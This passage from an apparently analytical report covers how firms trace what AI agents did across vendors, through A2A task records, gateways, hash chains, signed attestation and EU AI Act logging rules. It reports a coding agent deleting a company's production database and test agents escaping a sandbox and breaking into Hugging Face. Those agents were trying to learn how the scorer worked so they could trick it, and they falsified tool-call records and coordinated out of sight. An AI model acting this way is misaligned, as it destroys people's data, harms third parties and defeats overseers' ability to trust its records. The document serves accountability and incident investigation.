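| A2A | Context ID | Which tasks belong to one conversation | Does not cover the agents' other work |
| A2A | Message and artifact | What the bank's agent asked for and received | Does not show how the pricing agent got there |

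If the bank has kept the message and the artifact, it can at least tell which company's agent made the mistake. If its agent asked for "a three-month pause", the misreading happened at the bank. If its agent asked for a price and received a schedule labelled as approved, the bank can ask the pricing company why the schedule had that label.

The task ID is a better link between companies than MCP's request ID, because both companies use it for the whole job. Version 1.0 of A2A also lets a caller retrieve a list of its tasks, up to 100 at a time. A bank that had lost its record could therefore ask for the pricing company's copy, if the company still had one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the list contains only tasks the caller has permission to see. If the pricing agent had passed part of the work to a third company, that handover would have had a separate task ID, and the bank would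 probably need the pricing company's help to find it. A2A leaves tracing to companies' existing practices, so the bank can't assume one trace identifier covers the whole chain.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents work together without access to each other's "internal state, memory, or tools". Through A2A, the bank gets a card, a task ID, progress reports and a result, but it doesn't learn which model the pricing agent used, what documents it consulted or what alternatives it considered.

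A2A's designers call this preserving opacity. The A2A Protocol introduction argues that it improves security and protects intellectual property. Both arguments are convincing for the pricing company. A rival that could read the agent's instructions and pricing rules could copy the product, and an attacker who knew which tools the agent had would know what to target. The agent's memory may also contain information about other banks' borrowers.

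Opacity also has practical benefits. Agents built with different software can cooperate only if they don't need to understand each other's internal records. The bank benefits too, because it presumably wouldn't want the pricing company to read its internal policy on which borrowers deserve a pause.

The pricing agent can return a price without showing its working, but an investigator needs that working to find out why the price came back as an approved schedule. A2A doesn't prevent the pricing company from keeping a decision log and releasing the relevant part after a complaint, and the bank could require this in its contract. Even then, the log might lack the model's reasoning, because the pricing company's model provider may hide it from the company.

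### The broken attribution chain and the three tiers

Nian and colleagues give an example in which one agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the call that fetched the data, but not which agent started the task or that the second agent chose the add-on during the run. An investigator can identify the last agent in the chain but not who was responsible for starting it. Nian and colleagues propose measuring traceability as the share of actions whose records show the full chain, from the user to the service that carried out the action.

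Such a chain has to cover information as well as authority. Surapani and colleagues map the two separately, with one map showing who gave whom permission to act and the other showing where each instruction, document and tool result came from. The bank might be able to prove that its agent asked the pricing agent to do the work, but not know that a sentence in an outdated document caused the wrong result. That document could have come from a company with no authority over the loan.

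How much a firm can do about a broken chain depends on its relationship with the other companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, analyse this for the Australian government. They work at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and sort systems of agents into three tiers according to how much governance the agents share:

- Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent, as when the bank's loan agent works with the bank's arrears agent.
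- Under *federated governance*, several organisations use a shared environment and agree on its rules. The bank and the pricing company would be in this tier if they had such an agreement.
- In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs, and an organisation may not know whose agent it is dealing with.

Reid and colleagues argue that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on the tier. As agents cross more boundaries, a firm relies more on shared agreements and public infrastructure that it can't change alone.

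The tiers help in deciding whom to ask for a record, but they describe who governs the agents, not who holds the logs. A firm can fully control an agent and still depend on four vendors for the evidence of what it did. Before the bank hired the pricing company, it governed every agent involved in the loan change, which would seem to put it in the singular tier, where Reid and colleagues say an organisation has "unilateral reach over the whole". The bank could have changed its agent's instructions or switched it off at any time, but on day 75 it still couldn't get the records that its model provider and platform had deleted.

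In the federated tier, the shared rules could provide for a federated audit, in which each company keeps its own log and searches it on request. The companies would agree in advance on a trace identifier, the fields to record, a minimum retention period and who may request records. After a complaint, the bank would send the task's trace identifier to each company, which would return only its entries for that task. The pricing company would not have to reveal its other customers' data, and nobody would have to build a central store of records.

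Every company would have to consent to this, but only once, before anything had gone wrong and while none of them knew who would be blamed. The retention period matters most. If the companies had agreed to keep records for 180 days, the bank could have investigated on day 75. Agreeing only on identifiers would not have helped, because the logs no longer existed by then. A bank could probably get such terms from a small pricing company that wanted its business, but it would have a harder time with a large model provider. In an open environment, there may be nobody to sign the agreement.

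Standards may make these negotiations easier. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, calls for companies to keep logs of an agent's actions and outputs that can support an investigation. A vendor's certificate would give the bank some assurance that the logs existed, but not a right to see them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents. It also describes practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than the rest, so a bank that wanted contract terms for a federated audit would have few tested examples to copy.

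### Collecting traces in one place

The bank can start without anyone else's consent by sending OpenTelemetry records from its own software to its own collector, a program that receives and stores them. It would connect the tool server to the collector, create a trace identifier for each borrower's message, and turn off sampling for anything that can change a loan. These steps alone would have filled one of the empty rows in the bank's table on day 75.

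The next step needs the cooperation of the agent platform's vendor, because the platform has to export its own records and attach the same identifier to each tool call. Some vendors already offer an export, with limits such as the 72-hour window in Salesforce's trial interface, but a customer can't add the feature to a platform that lacks it.

The loan system's log may have no field for a trace identifier. If the system has a comment field, the bank's tool server could write the identifier there whenever it changes a schedule. The link would last as long as the loan record, and an investigator could follow it from the disputed change back to the agent's run. The bank would not need a new agreement with the vendor.

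Two records can have the same identifier without belonging to the same task, because faulty or malicious software could attach the wrong one, so it is worth checking that the times, loan numbers and amounts also agree. The collector may also miss records when a connection to it fails, since software such as Claude's desktop app discards telemetry that it can't deliver.

### A gateway that the bank controls

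To prevent losses of that kind, the bank can route every call between the agent and its tools through a program called a gateway. The gateway can record each request, decide whether to forward it, and record the reply. The bank could set the gateway to refuse any loan change that it can't first write to the log. This would guarantee a record of every change that went through the gateway, but it would also halt the agent's work whenever the log failed.

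MCP's July release makes gateways easier to build. Web requests must now include the operation type and tool name in their headers, a short section that network equipment can read without opening the rest of the message. Servers must reject a request if its headers don't match its contents, so an agent can't label a loan change as a lookup.

A gateway that read only the headers would record that the agent had called "change_schedule" but not for which loan or for how long. The bank would have to log the contents too. A tool's developer can copy some arguments into the headers, but MCP's specification warns against doing this with personal data, because every network device along the way can read the headers.

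Nian and colleagues tested a checkpoint of this kind that checked each action before it ran and wrote a tamper-evident record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, or about a thirtieth of a second for the four tool calls in the bank's example and about eight seconds for a run of a thousand calls. Few customers would notice either delay, since the model usually takes much longer to produce each request. Speed is therefore a weak reason for not keeping records, though the test didn't measure what it costs to store and search them.

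They also looked for security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617. This suggests that many projects lack the basic security that a trustworthy log depends on, but the figure doesn't measure how many actions went unlogged. In another experiment, they removed the conventional logs and could still recover some information about responsibility. Such partial recovery may help an investigator who has nothing else, but the bank would be unwise to plan on it.

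The bank can record its own agent's calls to a tool without the tool owner's permission, but only if the agent platform lets it route those calls through the gateway. This is simple if the bank runs the agent itself. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers and uses the vendor's built-in tools, the calls may never reach the bank's network. Staff can also connect an agent to tools on their own machines, which is how Elastic ended up with more than 300 MCP servers.

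In the pricing example, a gateway would record the message that the bank's agent sent and the schedule that came back. It couldn't record what happened inside either company's agent, but this record is enough to tell which side made the mistake. The bank can also keep it for as long as it likes, unlike the agent platform's copy.

### What a hash chain can prove

If the bank relies on its own gateway's log in a dispute with a borrower or a vendor, the other side may ask whether somebody at the bank has altered it. A hash chain can answer part of that question. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and changing the text changes the code. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

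hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Real systems use a function H whose results are so long and unpredictable that nobody can find a different entry with the same hash. A much simpler rule can show how the chain works. It starts from zero and, for each entry, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | What the gateway recorded | Calculation | Hash |
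|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read loan 42 | 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 | 42 |
| 2 | Agent requested a pause of 3 months | 7 × 42 + 3 = 297 | 97 |
| 3 | Loan system added $615 to the balance | 7 × 97 + 615 = 1,294 | 94 |

Suppose an employee later changes the pause in entry 2 from three months to one. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 42 + 1 = 295, so the hash should be 95, but the stored hash is 97. If the employee also changes the stored hash to 95, the auditor still finds a mismatch at entry 3, where the calculation now gives 7 × 95 + 615 = 1,280, or a hash of 80, instead of the stored 94.

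If the employee deletes entry 3, the remaining hashes, 42 and 97, are still correct. The chain shows that the agent requested a pause but has no trace of the change to the balance, and an auditor can't tell that the log was ever longer.

The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a manager approved the pause on a screen that wasn't connected to the gateway, the log would have the same three entries and hashes. The auditor would find an intact chain and might conclude that nobody had approved the pause.

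An employee who can rewrite the whole log can also change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash, giving 42, 95 and 80. The new chain is also consistent, so the auditor can't detect the change without a copy of the old final hash from somewhere the employee couldn't reach.

The bank can therefore send the number of entries and the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, every few minutes. The outside party learns nothing about the borrower from these. If the auditor received "3 entries, 94" at 10:45, the edit, the deletion and the full rewrite would all conflict with that message. Somebody could still delete an entry that the gateway wrote at 10:46 without being detected, if they did it before the next message. The interval between messages therefore determines how much can be deleted undetected.

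Digital signatures add proof of origin. The gateway signs its entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed them. If the bank gives its log to the pricing company, the company cannot alter an entry and pass it off as the bank's. But the bank still has the key and could sign a false entry or a rewritten log, so an investigator has to check separately whether the record is true.

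The bank still has to compare the log with an independent source to find a missing entry. The loan system's record, for example, would show the change to the balance even if someone had deleted entry 3. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems could also mark the start and end of each phase of a task, so that an auditor who saw "approval started" without "approval finished" would know to look further. The markers would not help if the gateway recorded neither of them.

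The bank can chain and sign its own log without anyone's consent. It can also hash the records it exports from a vendor, which would show whether the bank had altered them since they arrived. Only the vendor can protect its records from the moment it creates them, so the bank would have to trust the vendor about what happened to them before the export.

### Checking an agent that another company runs

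*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines signed records with a check on the other company's agent. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and decides which other organisations' certificates to accept, so they don't need a common authority. An agent signs its requests and carries a statement of its approved model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions, along with a signed report of what it is running now. The receiving organisation compares the statement with the report and refuses the request if they differ. A signed log links each allowed action to the agent and the model behind it.

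The hash could ease the conflict between keeping an agent's internal records private and investigating what it did. The pricing company can show the bank that its agent's instructions have not changed, without revealing them. If the bank keeps the hash and a dispute later reaches court, the company can produce the instructions, and the bank can confirm that the agent was using them on the day in question. This would also work for other internal records, if the company had given the bank a hash of them at the time.

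Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations and used two of them for security tests, with 14 kinds of attack and five models. Turning on all the checks raised the share of attacks that the system contained from 43% to 84%. The biggest improvement was for attacks that secretly replaced the agent's model, where the share rose from 0% to 100%. For attacks that altered the agent's standing instructions, it rose from 27% to 100%. The checks added about 174 microseconds to each request.

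These results concern stopping attacks and don't show that an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the log. The simulation also ran inside a single program, so its delay figure excludes the time real companies would need to exchange messages over a network. It is therefore too early to conclude that this approach is nearly 50 times faster than Nian and colleagues' checkpoint.

The system also checks an agent's model and instructions only when a request first enters the group of organisations. If the pricing agent passed the work to a third company, the system would not repeat the check there. The signed log covers only allowed actions, so the bank would need another record to find out that an agent had tried and failed to change a loan. Such an attempt could be an early sign of trouble.

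This remedy requires more cooperation than the others because every organisation in the chain has to take part. If the bank adopted the software but the pricing agent's maker did not, the bank would learn nothing about that agent. On 15 October 2026, Nguyen and Husain searched the public code of several other open-source tools for governing agents and found none that let one organisation check the model and tools behind another's agent. For now, a bank that wanted such a check would have to persuade the pricing company to install software that few of its other customers have probably asked for.

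## Two incidents that had to be reconstructed from several companies' records

After two incidents in 2026, companies had to work out what agents had done, with no shared identifiers or signed records to help them. In April, a coding agent deleted a small software company's database. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

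### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deployed a coding agent made by Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted PocketOS's database. A single request to Railway deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posts on X as lifeof_jer, described the deletion there in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

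Crane wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon". 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* dates his post to Saturday 25 April, so it was probably on 24 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th. An entry from Railway's log would settle the date. 6abc also describes Cursor as Railway's product, but they are separate companies.

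The cause is harder to establish. According to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised the token allowed this. The article warns readers to be sceptical because some of the details come from the chatbot itself.

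| Company | What it could have recorded | What became public | What rests on the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deploying firm | The developer's request, the agent's standing instructions, the file containing the token | Crane's account and the agent's "confession" | Which rules the agent broke, until someone checks them against the instructions |
| Cursor, the agent platform | The order of steps, tool calls, any request for approval | Apparently nothing beyond Crane's post | How the agent came across the token |
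| Anthropic, the model provider | Prompts and replies, if it kept them | Apparently nothing | Why the agent chose to delete the volume |
| Railway, the host | The request, the token used, the time, the volume deleted | That the data had been recovered | Nothing, because its log would record the deletion independently |

The "confession" is the agent's answer when someone later asked it to explain itself. It lists the safety rules the agent had violated. News headlines repeated it, including one in the AI Incident Database that quotes the agent: "I violated every principle I was given".

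Such an answer can help establish what the agent did. The agent probably still had the session in its context when it answered, so it could restate its actions, and Railway's log could confirm the deletion. The reasons it gave are much weaker evidence, because the model composed them after the deletion, when it was asked about it, and could have produced a plausible explanation whether or not it was true.

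Text from before the deletion would be better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 returns a summary of its reasoning by default, so Cursor may have received one just before the agent sent the request. Cursor probably bought the model access. If so, PocketOS, like the bank whose platform buys its model, had no contract with Anthropic under which it could request records.

Railway was the most responsive vendor. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, joined the discussion on X and helped restore data within an hour, according to ChatAI. Crane and Railway both said later the data was back. Crane had reported that every backup was gone, so Railway evidently had a recovery method its customer didn't know about. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) nevertheless lists "significant data loss" along with a 30-hour outage. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears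 to have published its own account.

Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists his complaints: one request could erase a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens carried broad permissions. These claims are a firmer basis for a complaint than the confession because anyone with access to Railway's documentation and logs can check them, whether or not the confession is accurate.

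### Seven days to connect two investigations

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI ran both with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents using the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

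The table combines three accounts. Hugging Face, the victim, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test and advise that it need not stop |
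| 5 July | | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents move through its systems until it cuts them off | Its transcripts record the agents' actions, but nobody has connected them to an attack |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
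| 19 July | | An alert flags unusual activity in its own network |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Connects the two incidents |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the victim, as a possible fellow victim, although OpenAI's own servers held a record of the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the companies discovered the connection when OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

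OpenAI lists two other matches in its technical report. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an account at a storage company that the agents had used. Nobody had designed these details as trace identifiers, but they served the same purpose. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the server name or whether anyone there recognised it before the call.

Luck also played a part, because the alert on 19 July concerned the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network, not the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate.

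OpenAI had also failed to connect records within the company. One team saw the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognize their significance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What Hugging Face could find out alone

By 16 July, Hugging Face had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It had a timeline, a list of the credentials the attackers had touched, and a way of separating real damage from decoys. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not who was running them. It thought the agents might be using a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open model without safeguards.

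Even this evidence came partly from outside the company. In a technical timeline published in late July, Hugging Face explains that the agents had taken over a computing environment at another company and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment while stopping the attack, and matched them with its own platform's logs. This let it reconstruct about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July.

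A victim can't count on finding its attacker's logs. Hugging Face recovered only some of them, so it could not tell from them how many actions were missing. Without those logs, it would have had to work from thousands of minor events spread across several systems, most of them traces of failed attempts.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

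Other victims depended even more on OpenAI. In its running statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials already exposed online. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners. The activity may have looked like an ordinary login to the account holders, so some might never have found out unless OpenAI told them.

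### What only OpenAI's transcripts could show

Hugging Face could see that the agents had accessed solutions to cybersecurity tests stored in five datasets. This looks like an attempt to steal the answers, and OpenAI described it that way on 21 July.

The transcripts suggest a different main motive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based an outside investigation on them, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and took part as a METR contractor.

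They found that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers. But the agents believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and would fail them for cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Much of the attack was therefore an attempt to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

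No log of actions at Hugging Face could have shown this. The models' reasoning text may not reflect their motives, but here the agents' messages to one another support the same conclusion. By 10 July, most of those messages were about ways to trick the scorer.

The transcripts also showed that more than one agent had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent", but Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

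People outside OpenAI had been asking for this information since July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes one of their questions about the model: "How did it rationalize its behavior?" OpenAI replied that it would publish a report when its review was complete. A few days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's 23-page account with OpenAI's brief update. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after admitting responsibility.

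### The terms on which METR saw the transcripts

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, including questions about the agents' reasoning, their cooperation and whether they had concealed anything. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the agents had used their messages to plan attacks on anyone else.

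The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also spoke at some length with nine researchers. They could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use to analyse the records. OpenAI also lifted the cybersecurity filters that had initially hindered the analysis. Hugging Face had needed similar help with its own logs two weeks earlier, and OpenAI has since added the company to a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models.

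OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It cited intellectual property and limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. According to the report's first page, the text notes any other redactions by OpenAI that mattered to the conclusions.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. The investigators learned only on that last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was an agent's name. While active, that agent had handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

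One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that the report was not independent "in any sense" because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice for more data.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of the criticism but stand by their conclusions. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

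Critics are right that OpenAI controlled the questions, because access required its consent. That is more reason to doubt the report's coverage than its findings. METR found, for example, that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which reflected badly on OpenAI. The bigger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI could examine some events, such as the agents' takeover of part of its network between 13 and 19 July, so the public account of that week comes from OpenAI.

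METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents of this kind and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Missing and falsified entries

OpenAI told METR that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. To test whether the set was complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, often because the agent's computing environment had reset, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity.

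The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An auditor comparing the transcripts with Hugging Face's logs would have to allow for some error in the order of events.

More unusually, the agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain false records of tool calls. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and rarely people. METR found only small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to spot.

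Signing the entries would not have prevented this, because the output was already false when it reached the transcript. Hugging Face's logs could expose false entries about actions in its systems, but METR's two main sources, the transcripts and the message board, both came from OpenAI. The transcripts do support Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents on 13 July.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages. METR saw failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and thinks it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way. However, METR had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

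Finally, three people had too much material to read in six days. There were more than a thousand transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart.

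The analysing agents also tended to side with the agents they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a misleadingly harmless description, and the analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysing agent to review the case, it suggested that the behaviour was less worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but couldn't rule it out.

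### Demands that OpenAI cannot simply refuse

A group of state attorneys general has asked for some of the information that METR's agreement excluded. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, demands that OpenAI preserve its records, including its safety policies for testing models and any internal complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards. The letter warns of "spoliation sanctions", or penalties for destroying evidence.

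On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena (a legal demand for information) to OpenAI as part of an investigation into the company's oversight and safeguards. OpenAI can challenge a subpoena in court, but it can't choose the questions the way it could with METR. However, a state may keep the information it receives confidential, so Hugging Face and the public might not see it.

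Even with a subpoena, a state can obtain only records that still exist. When OpenAI rebuilt the server that agents had taken over in early July, it cleared their first message board, though it says it had preserved the old server's storage. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, the day its staff began shutting it down. The attorneys general sent their letter two weeks later.

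## The EU AI Act: a duty to keep logs "under their control"

The attorneys general could demand only the records that OpenAI still had when they wrote. The EU's AI Act will require companies to record what "high-risk" AI systems do and keep the logs for at least six months, whether or not anything goes wrong. The duty does not cover other systems or apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is also limited to logs under a company's own control, and vendors held most of the records of the bank's loan agent.

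### How the articles fit together

The Act gives most of its duties to two parties. The system provider ("provider" in the Act) develops an AI system, or pays someone else to develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. One company can be both, and neither has to be the company that runs the language model.

A high-risk system must be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which reproduces the text of the law. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and major modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input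 that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for a credit system, so it does not expressly require a record of who approved a payment pause.

Article 19 requires the system provider to keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*). The provider must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, with the same limit (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under both articles, banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

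Article 21 lets authorities see a system provider's logs if they give reasons for the request, but again only those under the provider's control. It gives no access to a deployer or to a borrower with a complaint.

Article 25 requires the system provider to have a written agreement with any company whose model, tool or service forms part of the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened this rule in July 2026. It names AI models explicitly and adds a fine, which for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppliers that publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

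The fine applies to "providers and operators". A company that develops a general-purpose model is a provider under the Act, but a vendor of ordinary software is not clearly a provider or an operator. A tool vendor that refused to sign an agreement might therefore escape the fine.

### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include hiring, education, access to public benefits and judging a person's creditworthiness. The product rules cover AI that is itself a product needing an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or that is a safety component of such a product.

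The bank's agent, as first described, is probably not high-risk. It answered borrowers' questions and changed repayment schedules, while the Annex III entry on credit covers systems intended to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score. If the agent was not high-risk, none of the logging articles would have applied to the mistaken pause. The agent probably would be high-risk if the bank also had it judge whether each borrower could afford to resume payments, and grant pauses on that basis. Either version could start the same unwanted pause and add the same interest to the loan. The classification depends on what the system is for, so an agent with permission to change every loan in the bank may still not count as high-risk.

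Some Annex III systems are exempt because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. Judging a borrower's ability to pay nearly always involves profiling. Fraud detection has its own exception. A provider that relies on the narrow-task exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market.

The logging duty would probably not have covered any of the agents in the earlier incidents either. Copilot was summarising office files, Drift was handling sales enquiries, and the Cursor agent at PocketOS was writing code. The EU's amendment mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, and it has no separate logging rules for agents.

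Duties are harder to assign for general-purpose products. If a firm set up Claude Cowork to rank job applicants, this would make Cowork a high-risk system and, under Article 25, make the firm its provider. Anthropic would then have to supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give the firm targeted technical access. A vendor can avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms that clearly prohibits customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. The rule on written agreements with suppliers has no such exception, so the vendor might still have to help under that rule, but the Act does not make clear how the two rules fit together.

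### Who owes which record of the loan change

Suppose the bank's agent does judge what borrowers can afford and the Act's duties already apply. The bank built the agent and uses it under its own name, so the bank is both the system provider and the deployer. The companies that sell the bank a model, a platform, computing power and loan software are suppliers. The table shows what the retention articles would require.

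| Record | Holder and retention period | Must the bank keep it for six months? | Must the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the bank's tool server | The bank | Yes | – |
| Order of steps, tool calls, approvals | Agent platform, 60 days | Yes for any copy the bank has; unclear for the platform's own copy | No |
| Prompts and replies | Model provider, 30 days | Yes for any copy the bank has; unclear for the provider's own copy | No |
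| Machines started, permissions changed | Cloud host, 90 days | Probably not, because the AI system did not generate it | No |
| Old and new repayment schedule | Loan system, 180 days | Probably not, for the same reason | No |

The first row is a real improvement. The Act would give the bank a strong reason to switch on logging for its tool server, because a request to change a loan is relevant to monitoring a credit agent. The bank could then have read on day 75 what the agent asked the loan system to do.

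The model provider may delete its copy after 30 days because it is neither the system provider nor the deployer of the bank's agent. The Act's separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models don't require those companies to keep customers' prompts.

The result would be different if the platform's vendor had sold the bank a finished credit agent under the vendor's own name. The vendor would then be the system provider, and deleting its log after 60 days would break Article 19. When the bank builds its own agent on the platform, the bank is the provider, so Article 19 does not require the vendor to keep the log for longer, even if the software and data are identical.

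However, buying the finished agent would not give the bank a right to read the vendor's log. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the log, and Article 21 gives authorities access to it. The vendor would also hold the required agreement with the model provider, so the bank would have to negotiate access in its own contract.

### The argument over control

The Act does not define "control". On a narrow reading, a company controls only the logs on its own systems, so the bank never controlled the platform's record of approvals and had no duty to keep it. On a broader reading, a company also controls any log it could get by changing a setting or requesting an export, so the bank controlled the record until day 60 and broke the law by not exporting it.

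There is a good case for some limit, because companies cannot keep logs they do not hold. A limit puts the duty on the company that can carry it out. Without one, the bank would be liable when its model provider deleted prompts on day 30 under a policy the bank could not change. A small firm would have even less chance of negotiating a longer period. The limit also means that the system provider and the deployer don't both have to store complete copies of a borrower's messages, which would be hard to reconcile with data protection law.

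But that last argument works only if the company holding the log has a duty to keep it. In this case the bank has that duty, but the prompts may be held only by the model provider, which doesn't. The provider can then delete the record on day 30 without either company breaking the retention rules. Limiting the duty to logs under a firm's control also gives firms a reason to leave logs with their vendors. If a bank copies every prompt, it has to store the copies for six months and show them to its supervisor on request. It can avoid that work by not copying them.

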